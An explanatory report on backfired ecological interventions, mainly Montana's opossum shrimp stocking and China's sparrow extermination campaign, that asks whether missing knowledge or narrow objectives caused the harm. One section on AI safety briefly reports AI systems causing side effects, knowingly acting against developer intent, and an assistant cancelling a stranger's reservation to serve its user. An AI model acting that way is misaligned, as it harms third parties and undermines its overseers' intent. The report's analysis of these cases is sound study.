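# Backfired ecological interventions: missing knowledge or narrow objectives?

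## Two explanations of a backfired intervention and how to tell them apart

An ecological intervention is a deliberate change that people make to a living system to get something from it, such as more fish, more grain or fewer weeds. People have moved species between continents, killed off animals that ate their crops and diverted rivers to water fields. Many of these projects did what their planners wanted. Others backfired, meaning that they caused large unintended harm, sometimes to the thing the planners were trying to increase.

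Six such failures are well documented. Wildlife managers in Montana stocked lakes with opossum shrimp as food for fish. China's government mobilized its citizens to kill sparrows. Agricultural scientists released cane toads in Australia and a thistle-eating weevil in North America. Officials in East Africa put Nile perch into Lake Victoria, and Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea.

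People usually call the harm from these interventions "unintended consequences", a phrase that covers two different explanations. The people in charge may not have known enough about the ecosystem, and would have done something else if they had. Or they may have been willing to go ahead even with that knowledge, because what was lost did not count towards their goal. It makes sense to pay for research and run small trials first if the problem is missing knowledge. But if the problem is a narrow goal, research will only give the people in charge a more accurate account of a loss they do not mind, and the remedy is to change the goal or who sets it.

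### A decision rule

In this section, an *objective* is what a decision-maker is trying to increase, including how much weight each outcome gets. A *model* is the decision-maker's beliefs about what each action will cause. An *optimizer* is any person, institution or machine that picks the action that best serves its objective according to its model. A *side effect* is any consequence of an action other than its purpose, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

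An optimizer in this sense chooses the action *a* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ wᵢ × Eₘ[xᵢ(a)]

Here xᵢ(a) is how much of outcome *i* follows from action *a*, Eₘ is the average amount the decision-maker expects given model *m*, and wᵢ is the weight on that outcome. The formula is useful because it separates beliefs from weights, so we can change one while holding the other fixed. No ministry has ever followed it exactly, and a plain sum cannot express a rule such as "no deaths under any circumstances".

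A decision-maker's evaluation of an intervention can leave out a harm for two reasons. The harm may be an *unmodelled effect*, a consequence the decision-maker did not foresee and so could not count, however heavily they would have weighted it. Or it may be an *unweighted effect*, which has no weight in the objective even if the decision-maker clearly foresaw it. A single harm can be both.

Take an invented example. A planner can divert the whole of a river to irrigate farmland, or half of it. Either way some of the river bed dries out, and dust from it makes people ill. On a common scale, the true consequences are these:

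| | Crops | Fishery | Illness from dust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the whole river | +100 | −30 | −90 | −20 |
| Divert half | +60 | −10 | −15 | +35 |

The planner gives crops and the fishery a weight of 1 each and gives illness no weight. The planner also has no idea that there will be any dust. On those terms the whole river scores 70 and half the river scores 50, so the planner takes the whole river. (The damage to the fishery is neither unmodelled nor unweighted. The planner saw it coming, counted it in full and judged the crops to be worth more.)

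Now correct the planner's errors, separately and then together:

| Correction | Whole river | Half | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 | Whole |
| Accurate model, same objective | 70 | 50 | Whole |
| Same model, illness given a weight of 1 | 70 | 50 | Whole |
| Both | −20 | 35 | Half |

The planner would reverse the decision only with both an accurate forecast of the dust and concern for the people it makes sick. With only the forecast, the planner still gives the dust no weight, and with only the concern, the planner still expects nobody to fall ill.

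Suppose the planner gives illness a weight *w* and assigns probability *p* to the dust coming. The whole river then scores 70 − 90*wp* and half scores 50 − 15*wp*, so half scores higher when *wp* exceeds 4/15, or about 0.27. A planner who gave illness full weight would have needed only a 27% suspicion of the dust to prefer half, and one who was certain of the dust would have needed to care about illness only roughly a quarter as much as about crops. But because the weight and the probability are multiplied, if either is exactly zero the other makes no difference.

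Most real cases are easier to fix than this one, needing only one correction. An accurate model alone would have prevented the harm if the planner had already counted illness as a cost but failed to foresee the dust. If the planner had foreseen the dust and ignored it, a wider objective would have been enough.

### The same distinction in AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar distinction, sorting accidents with AI systems by where the process went wrong. Sometimes the designer has specified the wrong objective, and harm follows "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Sometimes the objective is right, and the system would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, but it has learned from too little data or from badly chosen data. The paper attributes side effects to the wrong objective, because rewarding only one thing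 in effect gives everything else no weight. In its example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its way.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, put more of the blame on models. Self-driving cars in Boston, instructed not to hit obstacles, stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The cars' models did not include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds. Engineers solved the problem by adding it, which makes this a clear case of missing knowledge. The researchers also blame the limited scope of the model when a car drives fast through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian. In this report's terms, that looks like a narrow objective instead. Even a car that predicted the splash perfectly would drive through the puddle fast if its objective counted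 only travel time and gave no weight to keeping pedestrians dry.

The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, though. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without being aware that the scratch is undesirable. Whether the gap is in the robot's model or its objective depends on what the robot is trying to do. If it is trying to move boxes, the gap is in its objective, which gives the wall no weight. But if it is trying to do what its owner wants, the owner's dislike of scratches is a fact about the world that it has failed to learn, and better knowledge would fix the problem. The same is true of a government department that sincerely means to serve the public but has never found out what the public values.

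*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), written mostly at Google DeepMind, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the AI knows. A "mistake" is harm that the system did not know it would cause, as when an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. "Misalignment" is harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. The paper lists better AI capabilities among the remedies for mistakes. For misalignment, it proposes better oversight and training, with monitoring in case those fail. This distinction matters for the claim that a highly capable AI would be too competent to cause a catastrophe by accident.

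CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a small everyday example in which a user asked an AI assistant to move them up the waitlist for a gym class, and the assistant cancelled someone else's reservation. Better foresight would probably not have helped that person, because the assistant made the cancellation itself.

### Three pieces of evidence

In historical cases, we can't look up how much weight the decision-makers gave each objective. We can only imagine the decision again with one thing changed, and look at how the people involved behaved afterwards.

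The *better-knowledge test* is whether decision-makers with the same objective would have chosen differently had they known what later research established about the consequences, including things that no scientist knew at the time. If so, missing knowledge explains the harm. This is most likely when the project failed to achieve its own objective.

The *wider-objective test* re-evaluates the decision using the model of the time, but gives weight to what was lost. That model includes doubts and warnings as well as firm beliefs. These matter because, as in the river example, a planner who cares about illness may change course on a fairly weak suspicion. Deciding how much weight to add is difficult, because a large enough weight on almost anything would stop almost any project. The result is most informative when a modest weight is enough to change the decision.

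Both tests can come out positive. A project may do foreseen damage that its planners ignored and also fail at its own goal for reasons they could not have foreseen, in which case either correction would have stopped it. Both tests can also come out negative, as they do for the planner of the river, because the harm had two causes and removing only one would not have prevented it.

Both tests rely on imagined decisions, and people who describe their own past motives have good reason to plead ignorance. The *response to discovery*, meaning what the decision-makers did once the harm was plain to them, therefore matters. When dust starts to blow off the river bed, the planner learns what the model missed without having to investigate. A planner who had cared about illness all along now values continuing at −20 and letting half the water back at 35, and so lets half back. If the planner gives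 illness no weight, the values are still 70 and 50, and the diversion continues.

How planners responded once the harm was known is also imperfect evidence of what they cared about. Nobody can recall a species that has spread across a continent, so inaction may only mean that nothing would work. Canals cost money, so a planner who would never have dug them may still reasonably keep them once they exist. Persistence is therefore strong evidence of indifference only where stopping was possible and fairly cheap. A prompt halt doesn't prove that the planners cared about everything that was lost, since they may have stopped because their own crops were failing. The response may also not reflect the original objective, because different people may have been in office by then, or public anger may have forced officials to consider harms that the original decision gave no weight to.

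### Why a narrow objective can cause ignorance

The two explanations are linked, because acquiring knowledge takes resources, and how much an optimizer will devote to it depends on the objective.

Decision theorists measure this with the *value of information*, which is the result an optimizer can expect if it learns a fact before choosing, minus the result it can expect if it chooses without knowing it. Ronald Howard worked through an example in a 1966 article that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. A company is bidding for a contract. The work could cost anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. If it could learn the cost before bidding, its expected profit would rise to 28/96, so that information is worth 1/96. If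 it could learn the lowest rival bid instead, its expected profit would rise to 54/96, so that information is worth 27 times as much. Howard advised working out how much it is worth to reduce an uncertainty before deciding what to investigate.

In the river example, a planner might give illness full weight and think there is a one in ten chance of dust. Without further study, the best choice is to take the whole river, with an expected score of 61. A survey that settled whether dust was coming would let the planner take half the river if it was (a score of 35) and the whole river if it was not (70), for an average of 66.5. The survey would therefore add 5.5 to the expected score, and this planner should accept any loss up to that amount to get it.

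The same survey is worth nothing to a planner who gives illness no weight. Whether the answer is "dust" or "no dust", the whole river scores 70 and half scores 50, so the planner makes the same choice and gets the same score. Williams and Johnson (2018), in *Value of sample information in dynamic, structurally uncertain resource systems*, note that collecting data about a natural resource takes time and effort that managers could often put into other conservation work. A planner who gives illness no weight will therefore turn down the survey if it takes any time or effort, and can later say truthfully that they did not know whether there would be dust.

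The argument holds generally. If a fact makes no difference to any weighted outcome under any available action, it changes no action's score, so the best action stays the best and learning the fact adds nothing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves a more precise version for single decisions. In a diagram of what causes what, knowing a variable can help only if, given everything else the decision-maker observes, the variable still carries information about utility that the decision can affect. The paper's example is a university that predicts its applicants' grades. In the hypothetical cohort, the quality of an applicant's high school affects the grade and gender does not, so the predictor gains from knowing the school but not the gender.

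Their result covers only facts that the decision does not affect. Illness from the dust comes after the diversion, so the planner cannot observe it before deciding. The planner could instead study the river bed to learn whether its sediment would blow away and harm people. But if the sediment matters only because it could cause illness, and the planner's objective gives illness no weight, the sediment is not worth studying either.

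The qualification about indirect effects is important because an outcome with no value of its own can matter a great deal through what it leads to. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) expresses the general idea by saying that probability flows from causes to effects, while value flows from effects back to causes. Suppose that the dust makes farm workers ill, and that their illness reduces the harvest by 30 units if the planner diverts the whole river and by 5 units if the planner diverts half. A planner who cares only about crops and fish, and not about the workers' health for its own sake, now gets 40 from diverting the whole river and 45 from diverting half, and so should divert half. The survey is therefore worth buying for this planner.

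That leaves a gap in the argument for rational ignorance. To know that the dust affects nothing in its objective, an optimizer must already have studied the dust a little. Vassend treats all decision-making as relying on a tentative assumption that no important shared effect is missing. For example, you may think that your orange juice and your medication are unrelated until you learn that together they produce a nasty reaction. You then have to add the reaction to your picture of causes and decide how bad it is. So a narrow objective does not justify complete incuriosity, but the only reason it leaves for studying a loss is the chance that the loss will later harm something in the objective.

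In *The value of understanding feedbacks from ecosystem functions to species*, Xiao, McDonald-Madden and colleagues (2019) simulated 10,368 small ecosystems whose managers did not know which species benefited from some function of the system, such as pollination. Finding out was worth almost nothing to managers who wanted to keep as many species as possible, but it increased output by up to 25% for managers who wanted to maximize the services that people get from the ecosystem. Unlike the planner, the first group gave species full weight, and the knowledge had little value to them because they would have protected the same species without it. The study is good evidence that the value of a fact depends on the objective, but it does not test whether narrow objectives lead to ignorance in practice.

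Historical records showing that planners did not know an intervention would cause harm are therefore weak evidence for the knowledge explanation. The planners may not have known because nobody could have found out, or because nobody in charge had a reason to ask.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton covered much of this in his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which lists five sources of such consequences. The first is ignorance, about which Merton made the economic point that time and energy are scarce, so nobody can spend all of them on working out what an action will do. The second is error, as when people assume that what worked before will work again, or attend to only some of the relevant features of a situation. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which the actor wants the immediate result so much that they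 don't consider other or later consequences. The fourth is basic values, which may require an act whatever its consequences. The fifth is self-defeating prediction, in which the forecast itself changes the course of events.

Ignorance and error are faults in the model. Immediacy of interest is harder to classify, and therefore the most useful item on the list, because what the actor wants leads the actor to overlook other consequences. The value of information makes precise how a narrow objective leads to ignorance in this way. Merton added that such an action can be a rational means to its immediate goal and still be irrational, because it defeats other values that the actor holds but is not thinking about at the time. A planner like this does care about illness, on reflection, but left it out of this decision. The better-knowledge test therefore holds fixed the objective the planner acted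 on, which may be much narrower than the one the planner would have professed.

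## Opossum shrimp in Flathead Lake: a stocking programme that starved the fish it was meant to feed

Flathead Lake, in northwestern Montana, is one of the largest natural freshwater lakes in the western United States. By the early 1980s it supported a famous run of kokanee, a landlocked form of sockeye salmon. Fishery managers had introduced kokanee to the lake in 1916, and the fish replaced the native westslope cutthroat trout as anglers' main catch. Every autumn tens of thousands of kokanee swam about 100 km upstream to spawn in McDonald Creek, in Glacier National Park. The run attracted tourists, as well as bald eagles and grizzly bears that fed on the fish.

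The managers wanted more and bigger kokanee. Kokanee eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in open water, and the managers thought larger prey would help. In 1968 the state's wildlife agency began stocking lakes upstream with opossum shrimp (*Mysis*), which grow to one or two centimeters. *Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement* (Spencer, McClelland and Stanford, 1991) lists three stocked lakes, two in 1968 and one in 1975. *Long-Term Effects of Nonnative Species Introductions to Flathead Lake, Montana* (Ellis, 2012) counts five between 1968 and 1976. The shrimp drifted downstream and appeared in Flathead Lake in 1981. They peaked in 1986, and Ellis puts their average density during the explosion at 125 per square meter of lake surface. The kokanee fishery collapsed the following year.

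Spencer and colleagues recorded the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Water fleas (a kind of zooplankton) per liter | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| Kokanee spawning in McDonald Creek, peak count | 26,000 to 118,000 (1979–85) | 50 (1989) |
| Kokanee caught by anglers in a year | Often over 100,000 (to 1985) | None reported (1988 and 1989) |
| Bald eagles at McDonald Creek, peak count | 639 (1981) | 25 (1989) |
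| Visits to the eagle-viewing area | 46,500 (1983) | Under 1,000 (1989) |

Dams and fishing may have left the kokanee population more fragile, but they do not explain why it crashed when it did. Two hydroelectric dams changed water levels and left eggs to dry out, and anglers often took half or more of the adult fish in a year. But the dams dated from 1938 and 1952, and several hundred thousand adult kokanee still lived in the lake in the mid-1980s. Most of their young came from McDonald Creek, which was largely undisturbed.

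### How the shrimp removed the salmon

Kokanee hunt by sight, mostly during the day and in the top 30 meters of water. The shrimp spend the day deeper, on or near the bottom, and swim up at night to feed. When Spencer and colleagues hauled nets through the middle of the lake in August 1988, all the shrimp they found at midday were at the bottom. The shrimp introduced as food were therefore out of reach for most of the time that kokanee hunt.

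Meanwhile, the shrimp were eating the kokanee's food. They prefer water fleas, which are slow and easy to catch and are also the main food of adult kokanee. Two of the lake's four main water flea species disappeared from the samples for several years.

The shrimp also fed lake trout, which eat kokanee. Managers had introduced lake trout in 1905, but the fish stayed scarce for 80 years because their young live near the bottom and found little to eat there. Once shrimp covered the bottom, lake trout multiplied. Those longer than about 60 cm eat mainly other fish.

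Researchers have disagreed about which of these effects did more damage. Spencer and colleagues emphasized competition for food and only suspected that lake trout had contributed. Ellis reports that later bioenergetic research, which estimates how much prey a fish population eats, found that predation by lake trout best explained the collapse. If so, more kokanee were eaten than starved. Withrow, in *The Flathead Lake Food Web*, reports that when the state tried to restock young kokanee in the 1990s, lake trout turned up with swollen bellies and kokanee tails sticking out of their mouths. That explains why the restocking failed, but it is weaker evidence about 1987, when lake trout were still increasing.

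The effects spread beyond the salmon. Zooplankton graze on algae, so fewer zooplankton could mean more algae. Spencer and colleagues saw only a slight increase in algal growth, and their experiments suggested that extra nutrients caused it. Using a longer record, Ellis and colleagues found that algal productivity jumped by 21% just as the shrimp population peaked, and stayed high. The timing suggests that the shrimp caused this increase, but a single increase in one lake can't rule out another cause.

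Spencer's team found little evidence that the eagles had moved to two reservoirs elsewhere in Montana, as local newspapers had suggested. The team had fitted 121 eagles with wing markers and 66 with radio transmitters, but observers never saw more than one marked bird a year at one reservoir and reported none at the other. Several hundred eagles still passed through the McDonald Creek area, but they no longer stopped for long. The researchers worried that more young eagles would die, because the bison, elk and wild salmon that eagles had once fed on were also scarce, but they had not measured any such deaths.

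They also did not know in 1991 what the shrimp would do to native trout. By 2012, according to Ellis, lake trout had replaced the native bull trout as the lake's top predator, and their large numbers were making it hard for bull trout and cutthroat trout to recover. The federal government lists bull trout as threatened.

### One success at Kootenay Lake

Montana's managers were following the example of Kootenay Lake in British Columbia, where biologists had introduced opossum shrimp in 1949 and 1950. Adult kokanee there had all been shorter than 30 cm. During the 1960s, anglers in the lake's west arm began catching some over 45 cm long that weighed 2 kg, and by the end of the decade the annual kokanee catch had risen from a few hundred to as many as 50,000. Other agencies copied the idea, and 134 lakes in western North America had received the shrimp by 1987 (Martinez and Bergersen, 1989,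 *Proposed Biological Management of Mysis relicta in Colorado Lakes and Reservoirs*).

The famous success at Kootenay was a weaker precedent than it looked, because it was unintended. Biologists there had introduced the shrimp to feed rainbow trout that had outgrown small invertebrates but were not yet big enough to hunt fish. The trout responded much less than the kokanee did, and nobody had predicted that result from an understanding of the lake.

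The benefit was also confined to part of the lake. Northcote (1973), in *Some Impacts of Man on Kootenay Lake and Its Salmonoids*, found that shrimp were the main summer food only of the west-arm kokanee. Kokanee in the north and south arms still relied heavily on zooplankton and had grown only slightly larger, even though the north arm had plenty of shrimp. The west-arm fish did better because they could reach the shrimp. The shape of the lake bed and the currents over it carried shrimp out of deep water into a shallow bay, where they had nowhere dark to hide by day.

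The phosphorus entering Kootenay Lake from the Kootenay River had also risen, from an estimated 232 tonnes a year to nearly 1,000, after a fertilizer plant began operating upstream in 1953. Northcote attributed the bigger kokanee mainly to the shrimp, but thought the extra nutrients might have helped by increasing the zooplankton. In the 1970s the kokanee declined, reportedly in part because a new dam was trapping nutrients. A. D. Martin and Northcote later called Kootenay an "inappropriate model" in the title of their chapter for Nesler and Bergersen's *Proceedings from the Mysid — Fisheries Symposium, 1988* (1991).

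Even without these details, one success is weak evidence for a policy. Under a formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next attempt will succeed after *s* successes in *n* attempts is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), if every underlying success rate seemed equally likely at the start. After one success in one attempt, that is 2/3. A one-in-three chance of failure is acceptable if failure changes nothing, but if it means losing the whole fishery, success has to enlarge the fishery by more than half to justify the risk. The formula also assumes that all lakes are alike, which makes 2/3 too optimistic here, because Kootenay was unusual in the respect that mattered for success.

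### What the managers could have known

The works cited by Spencer and colleagues and by Martinez and Bergersen make it possible to date the main findings and set them beside the stocking:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960 | A study of Lakes Huron and Michigan describes the shrimp's daily migration |
| 1964 | Biologists report that shrimp are established in Kootenay Lake |
| **1968** | **Montana stocks Whitefish and Ashley Lakes** |
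| 1969–71 | Studies in Colorado and at Lake Tahoe describe the depths at which kokanee live |
| 1970 | A study reports changes in Kootenay's water fleas |
| 1972 | Northcote explains the part that currents played at Kootenay |
| 1975 | Researchers report a collapse of water fleas in Lake Tahoe |
| **1975** | **Montana stocks Swan Lake** |
| 1978 | Researchers report fewer and smaller kokanee in Lake Tahoe |
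| 1980–81 | Similar reports follow from Colorado and Idaho |
| 1982 | An international group of researchers calls for a worldwide moratorium |

In 1968 a manager could have read that the shrimp go deep by day, but it would have been hard to see why this mattered, because the kokanee at Kootenay were evidently catching them anyway. By 1975 a published explanation of how those kokanee caught the shrimp was available, so the stocking of Swan Lake is harder to excuse. But the first report that the shrimp harmed kokanee came out in 1978, after the last stocking above Flathead Lake, so Montana's managers did not ignore evidence of that harm when they stocked there.

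In 1978 a zoologist was still recommending the shrimp as a "logical" transplant, partly because lake trout eat it. The researchers who asked for a moratorium on introductions in 1982 evidently expected more of them. Martinez and Bergersen did not date the individual stockings, so it is unclear how many came after the warnings.

The danger from lake trout was perhaps the easiest to foresee. Montana took its shrimp from Waterton Lake in Alberta, where shrimp and lake trout are both native, and released them upstream of Flathead Lake, which already held lake trout. Jim Elser, who directs the University of Montana's research station on Flathead Lake, argues in the National Wildlife Federation's *Flathead Lake* (2022) that managers "should have anticipated" the connection.

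### Was missing knowledge to blame?

Better knowledge would almost certainly have prevented the shrimp's release. Managers who wanted more kokanee would not knowingly have released an animal that wiped out the fish, even if they cared nothing for eagles or native trout.

They only needed to discover that kokanee can't catch the shrimp. Stocking would then have had no benefit, so even a small risk would have been a reason not to do it. Predicting the whole chain of events would have taken much more, though Ellis leaves open how much detailed knowledge of each species it would have required.

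The managers also had good reason to look for that discovery, because the missing facts concerned the kokanee themselves and were valuable even to someone with a very narrow objective. In the river example, a survey of dust was of no use to the planner because the planner's objective gave no weight to illness. The managers' mistake looks like the second item on Merton's list, assuming that what worked before will work again.

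The wider-objective test supports the same conclusion. Suppose the managers had kept their 1968 beliefs but had cared about everything the shrimp went on to harm. Concern for eagles and bears would have made them keener to stock, because they expected more salmon. Concern for native trout would have changed the decision only if they had suspected that the shrimp might hurt the trout, and there is little sign that they did. A manager with a general distrust of introduced species might have held back, but that would have required suspecting harm as well as caring about the species at risk.

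Managers probably did give native trout little weight. Between the 1890s and the 1960s, they had released more than a dozen non-native fish species into the Flathead system, mostly for sport. In 2000 the state agency and the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes, who manage the lake jointly, agreed to reduce lake trout through fishing to help the native species. The Flathead Beacon's *A 'Story of Invasions'* describes how they disagreed after that agreement expired in 2010. The tribes proposed cutting lake trout by up to 75%, while state biologists maintained that bull trout were stable and that the lake had a strong lake trout fishery. That dispute was partly about facts, and it took place four decades after the shrimp were stocked, among different people. Still, it suggests that the state agency valued native fish but would not give up much good fishing for them. The objective may well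 have been narrow in 1968, but widening it would not have been enough to stop the shrimp.

The response to the discovery fits this verdict but adds little support for it. The shrimp are still in the lake, and nobody knows how to eradicate them without wrecking the fishery or the water quality. Montana tried to restock kokanee in the 1990s, which suggests that managers had wanted kokanee all along. In Colorado, Martinez and Bergersen proposed introducing another species to control the shrimp. They compared 13 species that might compete with the shrimp or eat them, and preferred the deepwater sculpin, a small bottom-dwelling fish. This time they rated each candidate's tendency to spread and carry disease before any release. Yet they also judged that managers would have little ability to control the sculpin's numbers once it was established.

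A cautious manager might have run a trial first, but it would have needed a suitable lake and several years. A lake with no lake trout would have left out the predator, and from a lake upstream of Flathead the shrimp could have escaped. Of the 53 western lakes where Martinez and Bergersen list established shrimp, eight got them by drift or through water diversions. At Flathead about six years passed between the first shrimp and the collapse, and at Kootenay the kokanee did well for two decades. But the kokanee at Flathead were thriving without the shrimp, so waiting would only have postponed an improvement, whereas the release was permanent. Other agencies were already stocking the same animal, and by 1978 a manager could have read the results from Lake Tahoe instead of running a trial.

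## China's campaign against sparrows: available knowledge that did not reach the decision

When China's government set out to exterminate sparrows, some of its own biologists had already pointed out that the birds eat insects as well as grain. In Montana, by contrast, no one had yet reported that shrimp harmed kokanee when the state last stocked shrimp upstream of Flathead Lake.

The campaign grew out of a plan to raise grain production. In late 1955 Mao Zedong, chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, was drafting a long-term program for agriculture, and farmers had complained to him that sparrows ate their crops. The draft called for eliminating four pests within seven years: rats, flies and mosquitoes because they spread disease, and sparrows because they ate grain. According to Down To Earth's *World Sparrow Day 2025* (2025), Chinese scientists estimated that each sparrow ate 4.5 kg of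 grain a year, so killing a million sparrows would free up food for 60,000 people. The estimate did not account for the insects that sparrows also ate.

People started killing sparrows in some places in 1956. The killing became a national campaign in the spring of 1958, as part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to rapidly collectivize farming and industrialize. Crowds tore down nests, smashed eggs and shot at the birds with slingshots. They also banged pots and drums to keep the sparrows from landing until the birds dropped from exhaustion. Some sparrows took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing, whose staff refused to let the crowd in. The crowd drummed outside the walls for two days, and the Poles needed shovels to clear away the dead birds.

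The usual estimate is that about two billion sparrows died in 1958 and 1959. According to VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), an interview with the economist Shaoda Wang, researchers distrust this figure because local officials had political reasons to report high kill counts regardless of how the harvest was going.

### Why fewer sparrows meant more insects

Sparrows live mainly on grain in winter. In spring and summer they also eat insects, including locusts, rice borers and planthoppers, and insects can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet. Farmers see sparrows eating grain at harvest time, but they don't see the grain the birds saved by eating insects a few months earlier.

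The damage can be much larger than the amount the uneaten insects would have consumed, because those insects breed. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, illustrate this with the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard pair of equations for predators and prey. If *x* is the number of insects and *y* the number of birds, the insect population changes at the rate

dx/dt = rx − αxy = x(r − αy)

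where *r* is how fast insects multiply when nothing eats them and α is how effectively each bird hunts them. Insect numbers hold steady when *y* = *r*/α. If a fifth of the birds die, the term in brackets becomes 0.2*r*, and the insects start to multiply at a fifth of their unchecked rate. In the model, the extra insects then feed a recovery of the birds, but in China people went on killing them. The researchers ran the model 2,000 times, removing between 1% and 20% of all the predators that eat crop pests, and crop damage rose by up to 40%. They had no measurements from China in 1960 to put into the equations, so the simulation shows only that losses on this scale are plausible.

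In 1959 rural areas suffered conspicuous insect outbreaks, and in many cities insects stripped the trees of their leaves. Nobody kept systematic records of pest numbers, so the best evidence of the campaign's effects comes from harvests.

### Measuring the lost harvest

Historians had long suspected that the campaign contributed to the famine of 1959–61, and Frank and colleagues tested this. Nobody had counted China's sparrows before 1958, so the researchers estimated where the birds would have lived. They used modern sightings from eBird, a database of birdwatchers' reports, to work out which combinations of temperature, rainfall, elevation and soil sparrows favor, and then scored each county's suitability. Scores built the same way for the United States track counts by trained observers, and the Chinese scores loosely match the numbers of sparrows that provinces reported killing.

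Harvest figures were also unreliable because officials at the time exaggerated them. The researchers instead used county gazetteers, local histories that committees compiled from archives, mostly in the 1990s, with no production targets to meet. These provided data on 610 rural counties that grew rice, wheat or both.

They then compared how harvests changed in counties that suited sparrows more and less. For county *c* in year *t*, their equation is

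Output = βₜ × Suitability + φ꜀ + λₜ + error

Here φ꜀ covers permanent differences between counties, such as soil, and λₜ covers anything that affected all counties in the same year. βₜ is the extra change in output since 1957 in counties that suited sparrows, and it should stay close to zero if sparrows made no difference. There was no sign of a decline before 1958. Rice and wheat output then fell further in these counties than elsewhere, and returned to normal only around 1964 and 1965.

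The size of the effect depends on which counties are being compared:

| Outcome | Years | Per standard deviation of suitability | Above-median against below-median counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice output | 1958–61 | 5.3% lower | About 14% lower |
| Wheat output | 1958–61 | 8.7% lower | About 11% lower |
| Death rate | 1960 only | 9.6% higher | 38.9% higher |

Above-median counties scored, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores vary) higher than below-median ones. The crop figures are for each county's total output, not its yield per hectare, but farmers in sparrow-rich counties did not sow noticeably less land.

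These counties might instead have suffered more from other parts of the Great Leap Forward, so Frank and colleagues controlled for each county's suitability for rice and wheat, its population, and how zealously its province had pursued communal dining, steel production, the slaughter of cattle and the persecution of supposed rightists. The effect on harvests remained even with all these controls included at once and little more than half the sample left. It also remained when they trimmed extreme values and when they kept only counties with complete records.

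Sweet potato production rose in sparrow-rich counties while rice and wheat production fell. This is also what one would expect if insects were the problem, because sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts do less harm. But the government had also begun to let hungry farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves, and the increase among the 102 counties with complete records is too uncertain to rely on.

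The estimates are not very precise. Many of the single-year estimates are compatible with no effect, as is the rice estimate per standard deviation for 1958–61 when counties are weighted by population. The map may also show where the wrong species would have lived, which would make it a poorer guide to where the killing mattered. Frank and colleagues describe the house sparrow as China's dominant sparrow species, whereas Chinese zoologists in the 1950s were studying the tree sparrow. Even so, the evidence that the campaign reduced harvests is fairly good, because the drop came at the right time in both crops.

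### The campaign's share of the famine

Frank and colleagues estimate that the campaign caused a nationwide loss of 27 million metric tons of rice and wheat in 1959–61. This is 19.6% of the total shortfall, and their alternative calculations range from about 13% to 26%. They also estimate that the campaign caused 1.95 million deaths and prevented nearly 400,000 births.

The nearly two million deaths attributed to the campaign are 6.5% of all deaths in those three years, a total that includes people who would have died anyway. Estimates of the famine's toll run from 16.5 to 45 million, which would make the campaign's share between 4% and 12%. The figure of nearly two million is close to the top of the researchers' range, and their lowest estimate is 1.8% of all deaths, or a little over half a million people. All their estimates assume that the effect increases linearly with a county's suitability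 for sparrows and that a county with no sparrows lost nothing. Locusts fly, so counties with few sparrows may have lost grain too, and a comparison between counties would miss that.

Most of the famine had other causes. Farmers could no longer leave their communes, which weakened the incentive to work, and many had slaughtered their draft animals when the state collectivized them. The government took too much grain from the countryside and exported some of it. It blamed natural disasters, but later research found no abnormal weather in those years.

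Grain procurement also made the loss of the sparrows deadlier. The state required each county to hand over part of its harvest, and in 1959 the share it took rose by about three percentage points more in above-median counties than elsewhere. Part of this difference arose because the same quota is a larger share of a smaller harvest, but Frank and colleagues find that the state also demanded more grain. They think it unlikely that killing sparrows would have caused so many deaths without these demands.

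The higher quotas suggest the government believed that killing sparrows raised harvests. If sparrows only ate grain, the counties that had had the most sparrows should have gained the most from losing them, and could have given more to the state. A government that expected insects to ruin those harvests would have had little reason to ask for more. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin said that sparrows were mostly gone and that yields were growing steadily, but he might have said that anyway to defend the policy, so the quotas are better evidence than his speech. They do not show where the belief came from. Officials who boasted about dead sparrows may also have exaggerated their harvests, in which case Beijing was relying on false reports rather than a theory about birds.

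### What biologists had told the government

An agriculture ministry official consulted Zheng Zuoxin, a leading ornithologist, while the plan was still a draft. According to China in Perspective (2015), Zheng said that there was very little Chinese research on sparrows, and that they did harm at harvest time but considerable good while raising their young. He therefore advised preventing the damage rather than eliminating the birds. The government did not take his advice.

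Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered pest outbreaks, and had to import sparrows. He also described cities in the United States and Australia that had imported sparrows to control insects, and warned Mao that the question needed more research before anyone decided it.

Frank and colleagues describe widespread opposition among scientists, but the record looks more mixed in Geng's (耿, 2023) history of sparrow killing around the world, *近代以來“麻雀問題”的全球化與滅雀運動*. In January 1956, Zheng himself wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, that sparrows did far more harm than good over a whole year, and he explained how to kill them. Geng suspects that the clamor for the campaign had influenced Zheng.

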